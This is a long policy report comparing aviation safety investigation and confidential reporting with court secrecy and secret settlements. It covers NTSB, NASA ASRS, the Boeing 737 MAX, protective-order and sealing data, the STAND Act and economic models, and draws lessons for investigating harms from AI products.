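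NTSB recommendations are not binding. Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations the NTSB has closed, according to its figures. That rate excludes recommendations still open, and some recipients do far worse. A journalism centre found that the federal rail regulator had acted on only five of 81, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB made 50 recommendations in its final report. Six months later, the NTSB chair complained that the country was "no closer" to closing many of the gaps that had contributed to the collision.

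The FAA can turn a lesson into an order, called an airworthiness directive. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* makes them legally enforceable. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. It usually publishes a proposal first, according to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, but can act at once in an emergency. It grounded 171 Boeing planes the day after the panel blew out over Oregon.

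### Learning from near misses

The NTSB mostly studies accidents, while a separate system covers mistakes that end safely. That system grew out of a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

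The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 to pass on such warnings. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew or anyone else can report a hazard or a mistake, including their own. The FAA pays for the system but asked NASA to run it because people would not have trusted a body that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. An analyst may phone the reporter for more detail. NASA then returns the strip of the form that identifies the reporter, who can keep it as proof of filing. Analysts remove other identifying details, add selected reports to a public database and destroy the originals.

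Reporters also get limited immunity. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if

- the violation was inadvertent, and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and
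- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she should have noticed it.

The FAA may not use the report for enforcement, but it can act on what it learns from another source. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached. The immunity therefore covers honest mistakes that hurt nobody, and does not shield a pilot from the consequences of a crash.

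NASA received 11,992 reports in June 2026 and issued 35 alerts, according to its *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). Since 1976 it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. Some alerts have led to quick repairs. After one in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that marked a closed area, because pilots might miss it in bad weather.

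But NASA has no power to order a repair and does not check whether reports are true. In a report it published in August 2026, an air traffic controller described a small aircraft crossing the path of a jet approaching Teterboro Airport, near New York. The controller begged any organisation that cared about safety to review the approach, and wrote that controllers had been "screaming about this for years". The system's benefit is also very hard to measure, and NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

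### Hiding the source and releasing the lesson

Aviation relies on confidentiality too. It mostly hides who spoke, and publishes what they knew. A confidential settlement can hide both.

| | What stays private | What others can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Report to NASA | The reporter's identity and the original report | The hazard and how it arose, if NASA publishes the report or sends an alert |
| Cockpit recording | The crew's voices | The relevant words in a transcript, and the NTSB's analysis |
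| NTSB investigation | Some commercially sensitive records | The facts, the probable cause and the recommendations |
| Confidential settlement | The sum, and often the documents and the cause | The complaint, if anyone filed one |

Aviation's rules on cockpit recordings are its closest parallel to the law on settlements. Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets a court order the release of a recording to the parties only if they could not otherwise get a fair trial. The judge must then issue a protective order, and may admit the recording as evidence only under seal. These limits are stricter than those on most documents in a product liability case, but they do little harm to safety learning because the NTSB has already heard the recording and can rely on it in its recommendations.

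Defenders of confidential settlements are right that people disclose more in confidence. But in aviation, confidentiality mainly protects individuals who might otherwise stay silent, and an agency with no money at stake decides what to publish. In a settlement, the company pays for silence and has no duty to share the lesson.

Protecting a source can also remove useful information. One report NASA published in August 2026 describes a Boeing 747 and a small aircraft passing within about 500 feet of each other at night, but it identifies the airports only as "ZZZ", so pilots reading it cannot tell where to take extra care. Investigators also cannot go back to an original report once NASA has destroyed it.

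### The Boeing 737 MAX

All these institutions existed when the same design fault brought down two Boeing 737 MAX airliners within five months. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on that one sensor, and Boeing had not described the program in the pilots' manuals.

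The Lion Air crash, like the crash of TWA 514, followed a near miss. The day before, another crew had the same failure in the same aircraft and regained control by switching off the motor that MCAS was using. Their maintenance log entry left out that step and the continuous stall warning, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew how serious the problem had been. A reporting system only helps if people record the important details and someone reads them in time.

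Investigators quickly recovered the flight data, and nine days after the crash the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if the aircraft kept pushing its nose down. The directive did not name MCAS. In December, FAA staff estimated that without a repair the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, trusting that pilots who had read the directive would cope. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after most other countries had done so.

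NASA's system did record some of the concern. In November 2018 an American captain reported that the MAX flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Journalists found the report in the public database after the Ethiopian crash. The captain was right about one of the problems but could not have known the details of MCAS, and NASA could not have made Boeing explain them.

Part of the lesson was available between the crashes, but the FAA misjudged how urgent it was. The FAA also lacked facts that Boeing had. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. No family is reported to have settled with Boeing by March 2019, so confidential settlements cannot explain why the second aircraft was still flying.

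Investigators and the FAA later published enough detail for a rival manufacturer to check its own designs for the same problems. In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations, mainly about the assumption that pilots would react correctly when several alarms went off at once. A month later, Indonesia's final report described the dependence on a single sensor, the information missing from the manuals and the faulty calibration of the replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. In November 2020 the FAA published the changes it required before the MAX could fly again. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once for each event and cannot overpower the pilots.

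Official investigators did not always agree. In their final report, in December 2022, Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the bad sensor data. The NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, and complained that the Ethiopians had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The NTSB published its objections, so readers could at least compare the two explanations.

Boeing settled most of the families' claims confidentially. In 2021 it also accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died in Ethiopia, and those families gave up their claims for punitive damages, so any trial would only decide how much compensation Boeing owed. At one such trial in November 2025, a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant. The settlements hid what most families received, and probably some testimony about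 Boeing managers' decisions, but they did not hide the technical cause or the remedy.

That seems to support the third position, but much of the evidence about Boeing's conduct came from investigators with more coercive powers than the NTSB normally uses. Candid reporting would not have produced the internal documents that revealed the 2012 test, which a US House committee obtained, or Boeing's admission to federal prosecutors that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

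### What carries over to AI

Airliners crash rarely enough for investigators to study every case closely. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 12 fatal airliner accidents worldwide in 2025, which killed 420 people on board and 33 on the ground. Even so, countries had published final reports on only about 41% of the fatal accidents between 2020 and 2024, according to the magazine Airways. An investigator of AI failures could face thousands of chatbot complaints a month and would have to choose among them. The NTSB does this with road crashes, investigating only a small number that raise new or serious questions.

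Aircraft also change slowly. A mechanic can still use the lesson of the missing lock ring years later because people are still flying the same type of seaplane, while a chatbot's model may be out of use by then. But every user of one version has the same software, so a single repair can reach all of them within hours, whereas an airline has to modify its aircraft one at a time. Investigators can also recommend changes before the final report. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations about helicopter routes less than six weeks after the Washington collision, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately.

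Airlines have an unusually strong shared interest in safety, since a crash can frighten passengers away from all of them and puts their own pilots in danger. AI developers share some of that interest, but a company may also win customers when a rival's product fails, and its engineers are rarely in danger. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes a collective action problem in which a developer that discloses its incidents damages its reputation and cannot be sure that its competitors will disclose theirs.

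Limited immunity would be hard to extend to AI. Airline pilots sent in nearly half of the reports NASA received in June 2026, and they have a licence to protect. AI engineers have no such licence and are more likely to fear losing their jobs, breaking an employment NDA or supplying evidence for a lawsuit. A regulator's promise not to punish them would address none of those fears. A reporting system for AI would need to protect them against their employers as well.

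Crash investigators can also rely on the flight recorders that airliners must carry. In 2025 the NTSB examined 529 recorders and other electronic devices from all kinds of transport. AI companies decide for themselves what most of their systems log and how long to keep it. A rule like aviation's, requiring the operator to preserve everything as soon as a serious failure occurs, would cost little compared with a new agency. It would have to cover the model version as well as the conversation, and the user's privacy would need protection similar to that of a cockpit recording.

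The United States has few trained investigators of AI failures and no regulator that certifies chatbots and can take them out of service, as the FAA can with aircraft. For cars, the NTSB and NHTSA already do much of this work.

### A board or a trusted third party

Reformers have proposed two kinds of institution. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued since the 2010s for a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB, to investigate serious failures. Avin and colleagues suggest a lighter arrangement that could start sooner. Until governments require developers to share incidents, developers could disclose them anonymously to a trusted third party, which would remove identifying details and share the information through a secure portal. This arrangement resembles NASA's reporting system, which aviation needs as well as the NTSB.

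The US government set up a similar board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. It had no power to demand documents, and some of its members came from technology companies. But it published a severe report on Microsoft in 2024, after Chinese hackers had read the emails of senior American officials. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign. A board for AI would be safer if Congress created it by statute, outside any department that promotes or regulates the industry, and gave it the power to compel evidence.

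Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a description of a failure might identify the developer even without its name. But NASA's system protects individuals more than companies, and a reporting system for AI could do the same. If readers guess which company's chatbot failed, the engineer who reported it may still be safe if enough people knew about the problem. The third party could also wait and publish several similar failures together, though other developers would then get the warning later.

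Victims have a different reason to object, because a company might send its worst evidence to the third party and then claim that nobody could use it in court. Aviation avoids most of this problem by protecting the report but not the underlying facts. An AI law could likewise keep an engineer's confidential account out of a lawsuit while letting the family's lawyers demand the logs, the test results and the engineer's testimony. The engineer would have less protection than under complete secrecy, but the family could still pursue its case.

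A board would also have trouble determining the cause of some harms. Investigators can test whether a lock ring was missing, but they have no such test for whether months of conversations with a chatbot caused a teenager to die by suicide. His parents might also reasonably resent an official finding about his state of mind. The board could leave that question to the court and investigate the product instead, establishing which safeguards should have activated, whether they did, and how the same version responds to similar messages.

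Neither institution would deal well with a company determined to conceal a defect. The FAA gives no immunity for deliberate violations, and nobody at Boeing told it about the 2012 test through a confidential report. A company with a similar secret about its AI system would be unlikely to volunteer it, so victims' lawyers and prosecutors would still have to look for it.

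## What court records show about secrecy and settlement

Victims' lawyers who look for a concealed defect usually have to accept a protective order. Court records studied by researchers based mainly at Stanford Law School suggest that judges do not examine requests for secrecy carefully, although defenders of the present rules say they do. The researchers also tested the defenders' prediction that companies would settle fewer cases if settlements could not be confidential. That did not happen with harassment cases in Los Angeles, but those cases are an uncertain guide to what an AI developer would do.

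### Joint requests for protective orders

For *Secrecy by Stipulation*, Engstrom and colleagues searched court dockets, the running lists of everything filed in a case, for the words "protective order". The dockets held nearly 80 million entries from more than 2.2 million federal civil cases, filed between 2005 and 2012 and followed to the end of 2014. The researchers sorted 2,250 of the matching entries by hand and used those to train software that classified the rest. In tests, the software recognised joint requests with 98% accuracy.

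Judges granted 95% to 97% of joint requests each year. The researchers counted a request as refused even if the judge refused only part of it or dismissed it as moot, so complete refusals on the merits were even rarer. Of the 727 judges who ruled on at least 25 joint requests, 392 never refused one. In tort cases, which include product injuries, judges refused 3.6%, slightly less than the average.

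In a 1996 study of three federal districts, judges refused 30% to 45% of requests overall but about 1% of those both sides agreed on. In most of the requests, one side opposed the order. Judge Kravitz had relied on this study when he told Congress that judges refuse or modify a substantial share of requests. Joint requests are also more common than people had thought, making up about 45% of all requests in the newer data, against earlier estimates of 17% to 26%.

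Federal appeals courts disagree about what a judge must do when both sides want secrecy, so quick approval is sometimes within the rules. The Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, which include California and Florida, let a judge accept the parties' agreement and consider whether there is good cause for secrecy only if someone later challenges it. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and the Mendoza family's suit against Tesla were in federal courts in those circuits. The Third, Sixth and Seventh Circuits require the judge to decide independently whether good cause exists.

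### Sealed court files

Judges should be stricter about sealing documents filed with the court. Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026), in *[Sealed Document]*, applied similar methods to more than 2 million federal cases filed between 2005 and 2011, following each for three years. Using software, they estimated that judges granted about 90% of motions to seal. In a sample of more than 600 orders they read themselves, the rate was 96%. They suspect the 90% figure is too low, because the software sometimes misclassified the denial of another motion as a denial of sealing. Among judges with at least ten rulings on sealing motions, either 12% or 15% never denied one (the draft gives both figures).

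Only about 3% of cases contained a sealed document, but the share was 10% among those that reached summary judgment. Courts issued about a third of the sealing orders at that stage, when the public has one of its strongest claims to see the evidence. The opposing party contested about one in fourteen requests to seal, and three-quarters of the requests drew no response.

Just under half of the sealing orders cited any legal standard, a tenth tried to apply the law to the case, and 3% contained a specific finding of fact. The standard judges cited most often was good cause, which is generally the test for protective orders and too weak for sealing. Some courts' local rules also wrongly use this standard for sealing. More than half of the orders sealed entire filings, such as summary judgment briefs, although judges are supposed to consider blacking out the sensitive passages first.

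These data are old, but newer figures suggest that requests to seal are still common and that outsiders seldom oppose them. Engstrom and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the law professor Elizabeth Rowe, who searched dockets from 2019 to 2023. In 2023, motions to seal were the third most common kind of motion, and outsiders intervened to oppose sealing in fewer than 0.3% of the cases with such a motion.

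### Could the requests have been careful?

Judges who review secrecy requests carefully can still have a high grant rate. If lawyers know that a judge is strict, they may ask for secrecy only when they have a good reason, and the judge will then approve nearly every request. The researchers accept that even a 99% grant rate could arise this way, so they looked for signs of care in the orders themselves.

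In a review of 300 protective orders granted at the parties' joint request, judges mentioned good cause in only 32% and gave a reason specific to the case in 17%. In the three circuits that require judges to decide independently, the figures were lower, at 24% and 12%. Judges left at least 78% of the parties' drafts unchanged, and many simply crossed out the word "proposed" and signed.

Judges refused 7.7% of the time in cases with two joint requests and one ruling, more than the average. If lawyers had already corrected their drafts after an informal word with the judge's staff, refusals should be especially rare in those cases, since the second request would have fixed the faults in the first. Engstrom and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this, because cases with two requests may differ in other ways. They also found little sign that lawyers were copying sound model orders that courts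 had written for them. Of the 18 federal districts with a model order, 14 had one that made no finding of good cause.

In the 100 refusals the researchers read, judges commonly found that the parties had tried to commit the court to sealing later filings automatically, had not shown good cause, or had described the secret material too broadly or vaguely. Many orders that other judges approved had the same faults. Three judges in one California district wrote 23 of the 100 refusals. If the lawyers had screened their requests well, the result would depend less on which judge received them.

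The researchers traced 40 of the unexplained sealing orders back to the motions behind them to look for reasons. The motions contained slightly more law than the orders, usually a brief citation of a local rule, but not the justification that appeals courts require. In one case, a trial court had let the parties seal 8,000 pages, but when they had to defend the sealing on appeal, they asked to protect only one page.

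The claim that judges routinely screen requests for secrecy no longer seems credible. A judge who gives no written reasons may still have thought carefully or questioned the lawyers at an untranscribed hearing, but that is unlikely to explain thousands of orders without written reasons.

Better screening might not have exposed many dangers. The software analyzed dockets without the underlying documents, so its results don't show how many orders concealed a hazard. Judges also approve most protective orders before the company has handed anything over. Even a close reading of the draft order in the Melton case would not have shown Judge Tanksley General Motors' damaging documents.

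### What California banned

California's Stand Together Against Non-Disclosure (STAND) Act provided a test of what companies do when they can no longer buy silence. The state passed it in September 2018, after reports that the film producer Harvey Weinstein had used NDAs to silence women he had abused. The act voids any clause in a settlement made since January 1, 2019 that prevents someone from disclosing the facts of a claim of sexual harassment, sexual assault or sex discrimination at work.

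The Act still lets the parties keep the settlement amount secret, and the victim may ask to keep private her identity and any facts that would reveal it. The parties may also agree to complete silence if they settle before anyone files a lawsuit or a complaint with a government agency.

California's Silenced No More Act extended the ban in 2022 to claims about race, religion, age, disability and other characteristics. By August 2024, sixteen states had passed some law on such settlements. Hawaii, New Jersey and Nevada also make confidentiality clauses unenforceable, while Arizona, Louisiana and Tennessee do so only when a public body is a party. Maryland instead requires employers with at least 50 staff to report how many harassment settlements they have made and how many included an NDA. Since 2017, Congress has barred companies from taking a tax deduction for a harassment settlement covered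 by an NDA. These laws do not cover people injured by products.

### How the comparison works

For *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements*, Engstrom and colleagues collected 262,553 civil cases filed in Los Angeles between January 2018 and July 2022, each claiming more than $25,000. Using software that analyzed the first page of each complaint, they identified 4,483 cases of the kind the STAND Act covers. They then compared cases filed in 2018, the year before the Act took effect, with cases filed in 2019.

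Among cases the Act covered, the share that lasted at least 18 months rose from 40.4% in 2018 to 48.0% in 2019, an increase of 7.6 percentage points. Among discrimination cases it did not cover, such as those about race or age, the share rose from 35.1% to 42.3%, or by 7.2 points. A difference-in-differences comparison subtracts the second increase from the first, which leaves about half a point that might be due to the Act. Looking only at the covered cases could have wrongly suggested that the Act had led employers to fight cases harder.

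The subtraction is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption, and they can partly check it by seeing whether the groups followed similar trends before the law. The team also repeated the comparison with a second group, employment disputes such as those over unpaid wages.

The table gives the results, with approximate 95% confidence intervals in brackets, calculated from the published standard errors.

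| Covered cases | Level in 2018 | Effect, compared with other discrimination cases | Effect, compared with other employment cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases per month | About 90 | −8% (−21% to +8%) | −12% (−25% to +3%) |
| Share lasting at least 18 months | 40.4% | +0.5 points (−4 to +5) | +5.4 points (+0.5 to +10) |
| Docket entries per case in the first 18 months | 43.5 | −1.8 (−5.1 to +1.5) | −1.9 (−5.0 to +1.2) |

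### Did the cases still settle?

Defenders of secrecy had predicted both a surge in lawsuits and a shortage of them, and the Los Angeles figures show no sign of a surge. Nor did the share of cases lasting more than 18 months rise sharply, as it would have if most employers had refused to settle without confidentiality. Smaller effects are possible. Within the estimates' margins of error, filings could have fallen by a fifth or more, or the share of long cases could have risen by ten percentage points. The researchers also inferred that cases kept settling from how long they lasted and how much activity they generated, rather than by counting settlements.

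The estimates for filings are the most reliable, because trends during 2018 give little reason to doubt the comparison and the pandemic had not yet begun. But the #MeToo movement may have encouraged some women to sue in 2018 rather than later, which would make the number of filings in 2019 look misleadingly low.

The other two measures have bigger problems. Before the Act began, the share of long cases was already rising faster among covered cases than in either comparison group. If that trend would have continued without the Act, the Act may have had no effect on duration, or may even have shortened cases. Docket activity was already falling faster among covered cases, though the evidence for this is weaker, so the Act could have increased activity without the comparison showing it. Both measures also follow each case for 18 months, and Los Angeles courts closed in March 2020 because of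 COVID-19.

The team had only six months of data on the Silenced No More Act, too little to conclude much. One estimate is a 9% rise in filings in the article's table but a 9% fall in its chart.

Blair Druhan Bullock and Joni Hersch (2024) found that after New Mexico restricted secret settlements in 2019, more people filed workplace discrimination and harassment claims and fewer of those claims settled. New Mexico is in one way a better test than California because it changed nothing else at the same time. On the same day as its settlement law, California passed another law that favored people suing over harassment, although Engstrom and colleagues doubt that it changed much.

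They also point out that the New Mexico data are sparse. One of the three sources contained only 17 employment arbitrations from the whole state over about four years. Another contained 51 federal employment cases for 2019, an unknown number of which involved harassment or discrimination. New Mexico's law also lets a victim choose confidentiality, so a large effect would be surprising. The Los Angeles data are better evidence, but one large county and one small state are too few to support a firm conclusion.

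### Settlement sums and evasion

The dockets do not show what victims received, so the researchers interviewed 22 lawyers, most of them employment lawyers in Los Angeles. Of the 15 who gave a clear answer, only one thought the Act had weakened victims' bargaining position. That lawyer, who defends employers, guessed it had reduced settlements in "maybe 10%" of cases. Several victims' lawyers said settlement amounts had gone up, though they mostly credited #MeToo and other changes.

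The interviews are much weaker evidence than the court data. The team wrote to 87 lawyers, and those who agreed to talk may not be typical. When settlement amounts are rising for other reasons, a lawyer can't easily tell whether they would have risen further if defendants could still pay for secrecy. Stanford Law School's *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026), a policy brief based on the study, concludes that legislators can increase transparency without "depriving litigants of leverage", but 22 interviews cannot support so firm a conclusion.

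The Act's small effects may partly reflect evasion. In seven interviews, the researchers heard hints that parties were still signing NDAs that the Act had made void. One victims' lawyer said a client could "just sign the thing" because nobody could enforce it. But a victim who does not know that, or is afraid to test it, may stay silent anyway. Other lawyers had tried to avoid the Act by specifying in the agreement that another state's law applied. The researchers found no sign of widespread disobedience. If it did occur, though, the small effects would mean that secrecy continued, and would be weak evidence of whether employers settle without it.

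Parties can also avoid the ban legally by settling before anyone files. In 2007 the law professor Scott Moss predicted that a ban limited to filed cases would produce a burst of bargaining just before filing, while victims could still sell their silence. The 8% to 12% fall in filings is consistent with that prediction, but also with some victims giving up because they feared publicity. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using court records.

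### Keeping only the sum and the identity secret

Stanford Law School recommends that other states copy two of the Act's exceptions, which let the settlement amount and the victim's identity stay confidential. Engstrom and colleagues think these exceptions may explain why the Act has caused so few problems. One defence lawyer told them that the amount was the main reason for wanting confidentiality: "once there's a number, it starts to set a market". Many victims also do not want to be named.

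The same rule would suit injuries caused by AI systems, because engineers need neither fact. In a small community, or after a crash that made the news, people may still guess who the family is from the other details.

The brief does not recommend the STAND Act's exception for unfiled claims, which would matter a great deal for AI injuries. A law with that exception would have let Uber pay Elaine Herzberg's family for complete silence, because the family settled before suing.

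### From harassment to faulty software

A woman who was harassed at work knows what was done to her, so letting her speak can reveal most of what happened. The cyclist's widow does not know what the car's software did, and the protective order would still cover the records that explain it. A STAND Act for product injuries would therefore reveal much less about the cause and threaten the company less, so most cases would probably still settle. A law that also made the technical evidence public would be a much bigger change, and we can't predict from the Los Angeles results how companies would respond to it.

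A software fault can also lead to many more similar claims than one manager's conduct. An employer accused over a manager's conduct may face a few more complaints about him, but every car running one software version may have the same fault. If a settlement reveals that fault, thousands of owners may learn that they have a claim.

Even then, a company might settle openly, because a trial would also attract publicity. In the earlier example, the widow has a $2 million claim, and an open settlement would bring the carmaker $3 million in further claims. If a trial would bring the same further claims and cost each side $500,000, fighting would cost the carmaker $5.5 million in total. It would therefore pay her up to $2.5 million in an open settlement. She expects to clear $1.5 million at trial, so both would gain from a settlement between those amounts.

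But a trial that the carmaker wins might discourage other claimants. If a trial would bring only $1 million in further claims on average, then fighting costs $3.5 million in total, and the carmaker would offer at most $500,000 in an open settlement, which the widow would refuse. If the two sides could agree to a secret settlement that prevented the further claims, the carmaker would pay up to $3.5 million and they would settle easily.

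In this example, a ban on secrecy prevents a deal only if an open settlement would lead to more money in later claims than a trial would, and the difference exceeds the two sides' combined trial costs. This is most likely when the company expects to win in court. Tesla may have expected to win after its two California trial victories in 2023, and been less confident after losing the Benavides case. When a ban does push a case to trial, the widow bears the delay and the risk of losing.

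A family's silence also becomes less valuable to a developer as similar claims become public. OpenAI already faces 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, so one family's silence would now hide little about the general complaint. The first family to discover a fault can ask for much more money to keep quiet. A ban on secrecy would therefore disturb settlements most in the earliest cases, where other developers could still learn of a fault in time to prevent similar harm.

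Florida's sunshine law on public hazards should offer more direct evidence, since it mainly concerns dangerous products. Two papers from the early 2000s found no sign that it had discouraged settlements. But they only compared the number of injury suits before and after the law, without a comparison group, and one came from an association of plaintiffs' lawyers. Lawyers also seldom invoke the law, so it may have changed too little to discourage anyone from settling.

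### A test for product cases

A better study would start with a state whose law voids secrecy terms about hazards in product settlements. Researchers could compare product claims there with injury claims that the law does not affect, such as those from ordinary traffic collisions, and make the same comparison in a neighbouring state without the law. They would need several years of earlier data to check that the groups had followed similar trends before the law took effect. They would also need settlement amounts and records of claims settled before anyone sued, which insurers could supply in confidence. Without those records, they could not tell whether filings fell because victims had given up or because companies had paid for their silence before they sued.

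A study of AI cases alone would have too few cases. Even with about 90 covered cases a month in Los Angeles, the researchers could not rule out a fall of a fifth in filings. The 33 lawsuits against OpenAI equal less than two weeks of that caseload. The study would have to include all kinds of products and then check whether software companies behaved differently.

An experiment could isolate the effect of confidentiality on settlement. Practising lawyers could negotiate the same invented claim, half of them with an NDA available and half without, and researchers could compare how many settled and for how much. It would be cheap, but lawyers bargaining with imaginary money may not behave like a company that fears thousands of real claims.

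A federal district court could run a more realistic experiment by randomly assigning one of two model protective orders to each new product case. Only one version would let either side send evidence of a danger to a regulator. Researchers could then measure how quickly companies handed over documents, how many cases settled and what the regulator received. This would test the claim by defenders of secrecy that companies disclose less in discovery when they cannot rely on it.

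## Whether secrecy makes products less safe

Experiments like these would show how companies litigate without secrecy, but not whether they build safer products. The economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum of Vanderbilt University have studied that question with a series of mathematical models. They derive what a self-interested company, its victims and its customers would do under stated assumptions, without using injury data, so their results are only as reliable as those assumptions.

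### Paying for silence

Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Hush money*, begin with a company that has harmed one person and may have harmed another. The first victim knows that the company was involved and sues. The second blames something else, such as bad luck, and will sue only if news of the first case reaches her. The probability that it does, γ, depends on how the first case ends:

γ(trial) = 1 > γ(open settlement) > γ(secret settlement) > 0

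If a second lawsuit would cost the company V on average, a secret settlement for x dollars costs it x + γ(secret)·V in total. Settling secretly rather than openly saves the company [γ(open) − γ(secret)]·V, and the first victim can demand a share of that saving.

The company knows how strong the case against it is and whether a second victim exists. The first victim knows neither, so she may offer to settle openly for a lower price or secretly for a higher one. The company's choice then partly reveals what it knows. In one outcome of the model, a company that expects a second claim pays the higher price for secrecy. A company that expects no other claim settles openly if it is highly culpable and goes to trial if it is not.

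In this model, first victims always gain from being able to sell their silence, and second victims always lose. The effect on safety is less predictable. Using the two prices, the first victim can sometimes extract so much that the company would have preferred a ban on secrecy. Allowing secrecy then makes accidents more expensive, which gives the company more reason to take care. Daughety and Reinganum therefore oppose a uniform ban and would let judges decide case by case. But their model leaves out continuing dangers. Both victims are already injured when the bargaining starts, so the model mostly concerns who gets paid.

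### Claims that share a cause

In that model, the company's fault in one case is unrelated to its fault in the other. Daughety and Reinganum (2002), in *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining*, assume instead that the company is equally at fault in both. That assumption fits software better, since cars running the same version share its defects.

Suppose a court would hold the company liable with probability π and award damages of δ, and a trial would cost the company k in legal fees. Fighting one case then costs it πδ + k on average. If it fights the first victim, the trial reveals π, and the second victim can demand the full πδ + k as well. If it settles with the first victim, the second sues only with probability γ. For a company on the margin between settling and fighting, the most the first victim can demand is the sum S that makes the two choices equally expensive:

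S + γ(πδ + k) = 2(πδ + k), so S = (2 − γ)(πδ + k)

If an open settlement would alert the second victim with probability 0.8, the first victim can demand 1.2 times what her own case would cost the company at trial. If a secret settlement lowers that probability to 0.3, she can demand 1.7 times that trial cost.

Secrecy makes the first victim's case more likely to settle and any case a second victim brings less likely to settle. Total trial costs fall because some second victims never sue. But the first victim gains less from secrecy than the second loses, and the average company is better off, so it has less reason to invest in safety.

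In the model, moderately culpable companies buy silence along with the most culpable ones, so a confidential settlement does not show that a company's product was exceptionally dangerous.

Daughety and Reinganum suggest that judges presume against secrecy when the same cause has probably harmed other people. Before sealing a settlement, a judge could require evidence, on penalty of perjury, that nobody else is similarly affected. A carmaker with the same software in a million cars would have difficulty providing that evidence.

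### When the company chooses how safe to be

Daughety and Reinganum (2005), in *Secrecy and Safety*, add the decision that matters most here, whether a company replaces its technology after learning how safe it is. A single company sells a product to N buyers in each of two periods. At first nobody knows the technology's safety, θ, which is the probability that one unit causes no harm. θ averages μ across the technologies the company might have acquired. Complaints in the first period reveal θ to the company, which can then keep the technology or pay t for a new one of unknown safety.

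The company must compensate every injured buyer who can prove that the product caused her injury. A buyer can do so with probability λ, which is lower under secrecy because victims cannot compare their cases. Each injury therefore costs the buyer and the company together

L = δ + λK

where δ is now the harm itself and K is what the two sides spend on settling a claim. A new technology is safer than the old one by μ − θ on average. Across N buyers, that improvement is worth N·L·(μ − θ), and the company pays for it if it is worth more than t. In other words, it replaces the technology if

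θ < μ − t/(N·L)

Secrecy lowers λ, which lowers L. A lower L reduces the safety level below which the company replaces its technology, so the company keeps some technologies in use that it would have replaced without secrecy.

The company bears the full harm δ, partly as compensation and partly as a lower price, because buyers pay less when they expect some injuries to go uncompensated. Secrecy changes the company's decision about the technology only by reducing what the two sides spend on claims. Reformers usually have a stronger mechanism in mind, in which a company hides a defect and escapes paying for the harm. The model comes closer to their account when buyers cannot infer safety from the price, and the company then keeps even worse technologies.

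Secrecy also affects sales. Buyers who cannot see the company's record may take a high price as a sign of safety, but they also become less willing to buy as the price rises. Otherwise a company with a dangerous product could charge more to make it seem safe. The safest products have the highest prices and so lose the most sales. The average safety of products sold is therefore lower under secrecy, even if secrecy does not stop anyone from proving a claim.

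The measure behind that result weights safety by the number of units sold, so it falls when people buy fewer safe products. A fall doesn't necessarily mean more injuries. Daughety and Reinganum point out that bystanders can even be better off under secrecy if it barely affects their chance of compensation, because fewer sales expose fewer people to the product.

Secrecy can reduce sales, which gives some companies a reason to prefer open settlements. A company chooses openness if it would raise profit by more than the cost of an outside auditor who can verify that the company hides nothing. Before the cost of the audit, openness is more profitable than secrecy when secrecy does little to stop victims from proving their claims. As secrecy becomes more effective at stopping them, the gain from openness shrinks and may become a loss, in which case the company would refuse even a free audit.

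A company that wanted to keep its settlements open could hire an auditor to confirm that it did. General Electric did something similar in the 1960s, when it hired an accounting firm to verify that it was giving its turbine customers the rebates it had promised. A ban on confidential settlements would spare the company the cost of an auditor. But Daughety and Reinganum acknowledged that few companies, if any, committed themselves to open settlements, which suggests that buyers were not yet punishing secrecy.

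### A worked illustration

In a hypothetical case, a product has injured one person. Five more injuries, each causing $10 million in harm, will follow unless the company spends $30 million on a redesign. Each later victim can prove the defect with probability 0.8 if the first case is public and 0.3 if it is secret.

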